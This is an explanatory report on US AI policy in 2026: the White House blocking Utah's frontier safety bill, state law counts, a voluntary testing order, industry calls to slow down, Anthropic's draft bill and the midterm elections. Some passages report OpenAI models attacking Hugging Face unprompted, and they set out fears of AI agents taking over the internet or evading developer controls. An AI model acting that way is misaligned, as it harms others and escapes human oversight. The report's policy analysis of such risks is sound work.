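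The national security objection is hard to assess without details. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted it was the real motive. He pointed out that David Sacks, the White House adviser who had criticized state AI rules, had also pushed to loosen controls on chip exports to China.

Republican leaders in Utah also opposed regulating AI development on economic grounds, because it could encourage companies to leave the country for looser laws, according to Cabrera (2026) in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. Fiefia replied that his bill would not interfere with development, only make companies explain how they would keep people safe. His case was stronger, because HB 286 covered companies that already had to follow California's SB 53, and they could have reused much of that paperwork in Utah. The child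 protection plan was the main new burden, and it would have applied only to very popular chatbots.

### How the Utah bill ended

A Utah House committee recommended HB 286 on January 27 by 8 votes to none (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill reached the House floor on February 5, according to the timeline in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. That day the House "circled" the bill, or postponed it without a vote. It went back to the Rules Committee on March 3, and on March 6 the House filed it with the bills that had not passed.

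These dates show errors in two press accounts. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before the postponement, but the House postponed the bill a week before the memo's date. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but it never reached that chamber.

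The memo therefore cannot have caused the original delay, but the private conversations might have, since they seem to have begun around the start of February. Once the memo arrived, House leaders had a strong reason not to bring the bill back, and Schultz's comments suggest they took the opposition seriously. The White House probably helped kill HB 286, but the bill was already in trouble before the memo arrived.

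Fiefia's other AI bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, fared better that month. It would make chatbots designed for relationships remind minors every hour that they are not human, and it would ban content that encourages minors to harm themselves. Schultz had promised that the House would advance the bill, and it had passed there by February 26.

This difference fits the order's exception for child safety. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), a White House official said the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. Yet HB 286, a frontier safety bill, failed even though it included child protection plans, and the White House did not offer to accept those plans on their own.

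In June, after the dispute, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won 69.5 percent of the vote.

### What Republican state officials want

On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to stop pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) quotes their warning that such efforts "risk infringing on states’ rights". They wrote that they understood why the administration wanted to prevent inconsistent rules, and offered to help make state laws clearer and more consistent. But they suspected that the White House wanted to prevent laws "holding the tech industry accountable", according to Nexstar Media's *GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts* (2026).

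Fiefia told NPR that Congress was too gridlocked to protect his constituents. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, argued that states notice problems first and can respond faster. She was only "mildly interested" in what Washington was doing.

Some Republicans were more sympathetic to preemption. Texas State Senator Angela Paxton agreed that a patchwork of state laws is generally bad and liked the idea of strong federal legislation, but she wanted states to keep their power to pass laws until it exists. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who had campaigned against the 2025 moratorium, saw the White House's March framework as progress. He still found the idea of ten years without anyone able to enforce rules "really, genuinely scary".

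In February, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, argued that regulation belonged to the states and promised to act against companies that sold "sexualized chatbots to kids". He was less critical of companies developing models to compete with China. By September he was also asking Congress for a national framework. Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX", but Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reports that Cox wanted mandatory safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, both of which had been in HB 286.

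These officials mostly accept the administration's complaint about inconsistent laws, but they object to giving up state rules before a federal law provides similar protection. Fiefia has also tried to reduce the inconsistency as co-chair of a bipartisan national task force of younger legislators that coordinates state AI policy.

### Did the order deter states?

The number of proposals rose after the order. Legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills by March 2026, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). That was already 29 percent more than the 1,208 that MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted for all of 2025. Trackers differ widely in what they include. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted only 210 bills in 2025 because it focused on bills that could directly affect private companies.

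Enacted laws are a better test, since introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) compared the first half of each year using counts from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

| By July 1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States that enacted AI laws | 39 | 29 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

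The number of AI laws fell by 10 percent, and the number of states that passed them fell by about a quarter. The order may have deterred some states, but legislative calendars could also explain part of the decline. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session. The states that did pass AI laws averaged 3.8 each, up from 3.1.

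If the order's threat to broadband money had worked, states with more of that money at risk should have passed fewer AI laws. As of July 1, states with new AI laws averaged $742 million in BEAD funding, and states without them averaged $921 million. But that difference depends on California, which Brennen expected to pass an AI law later in the year. Counting California among the states with new laws reverses the difference, with averages of $874 million for states with them and $780 million for states without. Party control didn't make much difference either. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

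The order may have had more influence on what states chose to regulate. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight of them under full Republican control. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. Legislators may have seen chatbots as a safer subject because of the child safety exception. Brennen thinks this is possible but notes that chatbots would probably have attracted attention anyway. Legislators had also begun to move away from broad AI laws before the order, after governors vetoed or resisted several.

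In 2026, a handful of states introduced frontier safety bills like California's, but by July only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut enacted protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers without the other requirements in California's law. Federal pressure may have discouraged some states, but the subject is also hard to legislate on because it is new and technical. These counts leave out any bills that legislators decided not to introduce because of the order.

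There is little evidence that federal pressure deterred New York or Illinois. New York's changes can be explained by industry lobbying and the wish to match California, and Illinois went further than either state. Federal influence is clearest in Utah, where the White House used private conversations and a memo to fellow Republicans rather than a lawsuit or a formal threat to broadband funds. That approach probably works best where state leaders want to stay on good terms with the president, and it gave the White House little influence over the Democratic-led states that have passed frontier safety laws.

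## The White House on frontier AI safety: voluntary testing and calls to slow down

In February 2026, the White House called Utah's frontier safety bill "unfixable". On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to voluntarily let the government test their most capable models before release. The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Over the following months, employees and then chief executives of leading AI companies asked the government to do more, including helping the companies slow down.

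### What the June order asks of developers

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined by their capabilities rather than the amount of computation used to train them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser.

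A capability test can catch small, specialized models, which Governor Newsom complained that SB 1047's compute threshold would miss. But the public cannot check a classified test, and a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will qualify. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking.

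The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are mainly responsible for designing the voluntary framework. Their deadline is August 1 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The framework would let a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government could also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early so they can better protect critical infrastructure.

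The law firm King & Spalding says the 30 days come before public release. In the text, they come before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier. If a developer plans to give a model to selected security companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access could begin on September 1, two months before the public release.

The order's section on testing expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. It also has no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests, so the developer could release it anyway.

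Most of the rest of the order concerns defense against hackers. It creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### A change of policy or an exception?

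The order followed the appearance of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called Mythos a "wakeup call" in Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026). On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release.

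Trump was due to sign a broader order in front of technology executives on May 21 but canceled at the last minute. According to PBS, he told reporters he was unwilling to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China and everyone else. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The economic argument therefore helped shape the order, even though its subject was national security.

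Lawyers largely agreed that the order was important. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, call it a "notable shift" for an administration that had favored a nearly hands-off approach. The Commerce Department's CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under a process that began under President Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Ropes & Gray (2026) therefore overstates the order's novelty in calling it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

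The White House denied any change, saying in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Trump opens the order by crediting his removal of Biden's rules for growth in AI investment.

The comparison with Biden's 2023 order gives that account less support. Biden required developers to report their safety test results but did not ask for the models themselves. Trump asks developers to provide their models voluntarily. This allows a closer examination than Biden's order did, but developers can avoid it by declining to take part.

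The order is best understood as an exception for national security. It covers one kind of danger, gives the leading role to security agencies and leaves the policy against "burdensome" rules in place. But in issuing it, the White House accepted that the government should test some models before anyone else gets them, which it had not accepted when Utah's legislators proposed much weaker disclosure rules. That makes it harder to explain why the testing should depend on the developer's consent.

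### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that Mythos had been a turning point and that transparency rules were no longer enough. His essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society might then need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

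The request was modest, since the signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. But they included senior people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the statement, they turned to the government mainly because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Amodei went further on September 12, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, because AI's growing ability to help build its successors had sped up progress since the summer and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. The attack did little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable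 group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
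3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compares it to bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, including during training.

Amodei also tried to answer the old objection that nobody knows what to do with the extra time a slowdown would provide. He agrees that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much safer extra time makes models.

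Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media that AI development should slow down, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

### How Trump and Sacks replied

Sacks was the White House's AI adviser during the fights over state laws in 2025. By June 2026 he had left the post, and Mitchell described him as a former "AI czar". In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI". He is also a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. So he, like Amodei, has money at stake in the outcome.

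Two days after Amodei's September essay appeared, Sacks told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). By September 16, he was presenting the panic as a political ploy by major companies. He suggested that the Anthropic employee's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump called the concerns a "HOAX".

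On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and announced an accord on frontier AI safety with six companies. The six were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

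Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). It is not legally binding, though the White House was considering whether to make it so.

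The accord included more of Amodei's plan than Trump's language suggests, and Amodei later wrote that it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it contained no general commitment to slow down. A company's board can learn from an audit that a model is dangerous, but under a voluntary accord the company still decides what to do next.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was its own. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

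The draft would make independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but it uses them to decide what developers must disclose and report.

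To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

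The word "imminent" would make the test especially hard to meet. In September, Amodei had warned that in six to twelve months, agents might be able to take over the internet. A judge might well have found that danger too distant to justify an order, even though it was one of Amodei's main reasons for slowing down.

The draft would also preempt state frontier safety laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, but not state laws on child safety and some other subjects. It was written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

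Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. With state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, but thinks the draft has better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

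Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The safety groups' objections were well founded. A company that believes AI could soon escape human control has good reason to support a law that regulators can update without waiting for Congress.

### The November plan and its speed limit

Amodei published a second plan on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that Congress base a law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development. The government could block risky training, whereas the October draft dealt with release and use. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

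Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The waiting period is meant to interrupt a specific feedback loop, in which a new model speeds up its developer's research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again.

The following figures are illustrative. They assume that a 90-day wait adds three months to every generation of models.

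| Time to build one generation | Generations a year without the wait | Generations a year with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 months | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 12 | 3 |

The wait would slow development only slightly while progress was slow, but a great deal if AI made research much faster. A company could complete at most about four generations of models a year, however fast research became. The delay would be shorter than in the table if a company's staff and older models kept working on the next model during the wait.

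Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, had called it "regulatory capture".

### Can companies slow down by themselves?

Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model quickly. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators shows that a company can adopt some safety measures on its own. Slowing down is harder because a rival can take the slower company's customers, employees and investors.

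This problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies can each either slow down or race. The table shows one company's payoff on an arbitrary scale, where higher is better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does. If both race, each gets 2, but if both slowed down, each would get 3. A law that penalized racing by more than one point would make slowing down the better choice for both.

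Real companies have more options than the two in this example. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each could promise to slow down for as long as the others did. Such promises depend on each company being able to check that the others are keeping theirs, which is one purpose of embedded evaluators. They also don't bind any competitor that does not join.

An agreement among competitors to delay their products could also break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop cartels from restricting supply. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The concern about cartels is a good reason to distrust a private deal between four powerful companies, but a weaker objection to a public law that Congress debates, courts can review and every frontier developer must follow. Rejecting both a private agreement and a law would leave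 each company able to slow down only on its own.

### Is product liability enough?

If safety is up to developers, as Sacks argues, their main legal reason to take care is the threat of lawsuits. Product liability has advantages over regulation because it applies to companies of every size, adapts to new kinds of harm and costs little when a product hurts nobody.

Liability works less well for disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $500 million. It would have a financial reason to refuse a $1 billion precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

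Lawsuits also usually come after the harm. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows that courts can act before a catastrophe, but by then the models had already broken into another company's servers. Liability could still usefully supplement testing, particularly for ordinary products whose likely damage a company could pay for.

### Would start-ups pay the price?

Sacks objected more specifically to the scope of Anthropic's October draft, which classified models as frontier systems if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

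He has a good point about a fixed threshold. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million (the two figures in SB 1047), then 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation. If the price of computing halved twice, they would cost $2.5 million, which many start-ups could afford.

But this is an argument for a better threshold, not against regulating the leading companies. Congress could let an agency raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or base it on revenue, as California and New York do. A revenue threshold could miss a well-funded company with few customers, but a capability test like the one in Trump's June order could cover that company without affecting harmless models of the same size.

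### Would a slowdown help China?

This objection applies more strongly to Amodei's plan than to state safety laws, because his proposals are meant to slow development. If a 90-day wait delayed an American model by the full 90 days, the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and repeated waits could use up the rest.

Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips while it seeks an agreement on safety. Anthropic has also warned that Chinese companies could overtake American ones if Washington does not close loopholes in those restrictions. Chip controls might allow the United States to slow down modestly and keep its lead, but they would not guarantee it, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them. The objection is also awkward for Sacks because he has pushed to loosen those controls.

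Trump's position on an agreement has varied. In May he said that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). By early October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Around the same time, however, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November.

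The United States and China could agree on a hotline much more easily than on a limit to how fast they develop AI. Each side can use a hotline without revealing how it trains its models, but a limit would require each to check the other's research. Until such checks are possible, the United States could slow down only as far as its lead allows, which depends on the size of that lead and how quickly China could close it.

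### Is it regulatory capture?

The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable. Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering in June, according to The Decoder, so it has strong reasons to protect its market position. In September, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows every company could preserve the current ranking, which would benefit today's leaders.

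The details of the November plan lend less support to the accusation. Embedded evaluators, blocked training runs and waiting periods would most restrict the companies with the strongest models. A company well behind the frontier could keep working while the leaders waited, and might catch up. The plan would help the leaders keep out rivals only if Congress set the threshold low enough to apply the same duties to much smaller developers.

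The October draft is a better example of how capture could occur. A large company can benefit from a weak federal law as much as from one that burdens its competitors, and the draft's critics in the safety movement complained that it would shield Anthropic from the government by making models hard to block and preempting stronger state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic was more worried about rules enforced against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

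Sacks's objection and the safety groups' objection therefore have different remedies, and Congress could adopt both. It could exempt small companies to reduce the risk that rules will crush start-ups. It could also give regulators more independence and leave the states free to do more, which would address the risk that large companies will write weak rules for themselves.

### What changes when companies ask for rules

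In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 relied heavily on the industry's predictions that strict rules would drive it away. That part of the economic argument is weaker now that the heads of several leading companies, which would pay the most under such rules, are asking for a slower pace. Their views are much less useful for judging what rules would cost start-ups or the businesses that use AI.

The requests also suggest a market failure. A company that slows down alone bears all the lost business, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk. Companies may therefore develop AI faster than even their own leaders think wise, and a common rule could improve on the market outcome.

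A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so by his own account a long delay could lead to many preventable deaths. For the economic trade-off, suppose a slowdown postponed a gain of 1 percent of GDP by a year. In a $30 trillion economy, that would cost $300 billion, which would be worth paying if it lowered the chance of a $30 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point. People who think the chance of such a disaster is far below 1 percent will reject that trade-off, while people who share Amodei's fears will consider it well worth the money.

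Endorsing a slower pace on social media is also easier than supporting a law that enforces one. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with a general call, not a particular bill, and Anthropic's draft was much weaker than Amodei's essays. Backing specific limits that would cost them money would be better evidence that they support regulation.

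## The 2026 midterm elections

Some AI executives were asking for regulation while others in the industry funded campaigns against it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and voters in dozens of communities restricted data centers the same day. The industry's main campaign network lost every competitive race it entered that fall. Technology stocks fell sharply on November 5.

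### Two rival networks

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed California's SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

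Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy, writes that the network believes AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects established companies and helps China. These beliefs are largely the economic argument against oversight.

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. The donation could still have helped the campaign indirectly if it paid for work that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from other sources.

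Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Two smaller groups tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry: Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic strategists. A third, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favors AI, supported Republicans.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Gage uses another tracker, which counts $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from groups that want lighter ones. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, still had more than $20 million left. A widely reported total of $250 million includes $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

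The public may not know where all the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Much of the campaign advertising about AI concerned data centers, taxes and party loyalties rather than the safety of AI models. The Democrats' House campaign committee encouraged attacks on Republicans for backing tax breaks for data center developers. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an ad that promoted AI but warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". But an ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

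### The contest over Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Hashim reports in *The AI midterms have already begun* that Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently a record for a House candidate. Many early donors were people worried about AI safety.

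Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count for the two networks together is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their primary spending. Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher.

In *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, Irwin predicted that a loss for Bores would make other Democrats more afraid to regulate AI, but the result gave them little reason to be. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without electing an ally. Public First alone spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, so he did not lose because the industry outspent his supporters. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

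Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, won the seat in the state's 11th District with support from Public First.

### The general election bets

The AI groups became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

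Caution may not be the only explanation. White describes a "back the winners" strategy among cryptocurrency groups, which give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards loyal politicians and improves the groups' success rate. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, which fits this strategy.

The table shows some of the larger sums that AI groups spent on competitive races. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and those for South Carolina and Montana come from Stan.

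| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
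| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |

White puts the South Carolina spending at nearly $4.1 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive races it entered, counting North Carolina, where it had supported Buckhout in the primary. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But all three candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

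Public First's results are a better test because it supported candidates from both parties. Gage names four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. Party seems to have mattered much more than the support of AI safety groups, since the Republicans should have done better if voters had mainly been rewarding candidates those groups favored.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the most impressive record of the election, as every candidate either group opposed in the general election lost. Between them they opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Here too, as Gage warns, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

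### The Democratic victory and the data center votes

Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to early results in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). That would give them at least 54 of the 100 seats if they lost none of their own. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might reach 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 of 435 in the House. By November 6, they had flipped more than 40 House seats.

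Democrats won Senate races in Texas, South Carolina and Kansas, where they had last won one in 1932. They also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which matters for AI because governors can influence where companies build data centers.

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

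Only some of the measures were bans. According to a report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational conditions on large operators that wanted tax breaks. Other communities adopted temporary moratoriums.

Winning 40 of 41 votes is strong evidence of local opposition, but it does not show that voters everywhere oppose data centers, because communities are more likely to hold such a vote where residents are already angry about a project. The measures concerned land, power, water and taxes, so a person who votes against a nearby data center may have no opinion on whether an AI developer should publish a safety framework.

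### Did AI decide the election?

Some commentators thought AI had a large effect on the congressional results too. Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, called the election a "wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, made the narrower claim that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Representative Lori Trahan (2026), co-author of the Great American AI Act, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

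The polls support very different conclusions depending on the question asked. The first three results below come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the last comes from Gage.

| Poll | What voters were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers |
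| New York Times/Siena, battleground states | The same question | Less than 1 percent |
| Reuters/Ipsos | "the most important problem facing the US today" | 3 percent picked AI |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers affected their vote | 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor |

These results are compatible. The first three questions let each voter choose only one issue, and in the national Times/Siena poll the most common choice was the economy, at 22 percent. Exit poll respondents answered a question specifically about AI and data centers, and they could call several issues major factors. Naming a subject also tends to make it seem more important, so the exit poll probably overstates AI's influence. The other polls miss voters for whom AI was a secondary concern.

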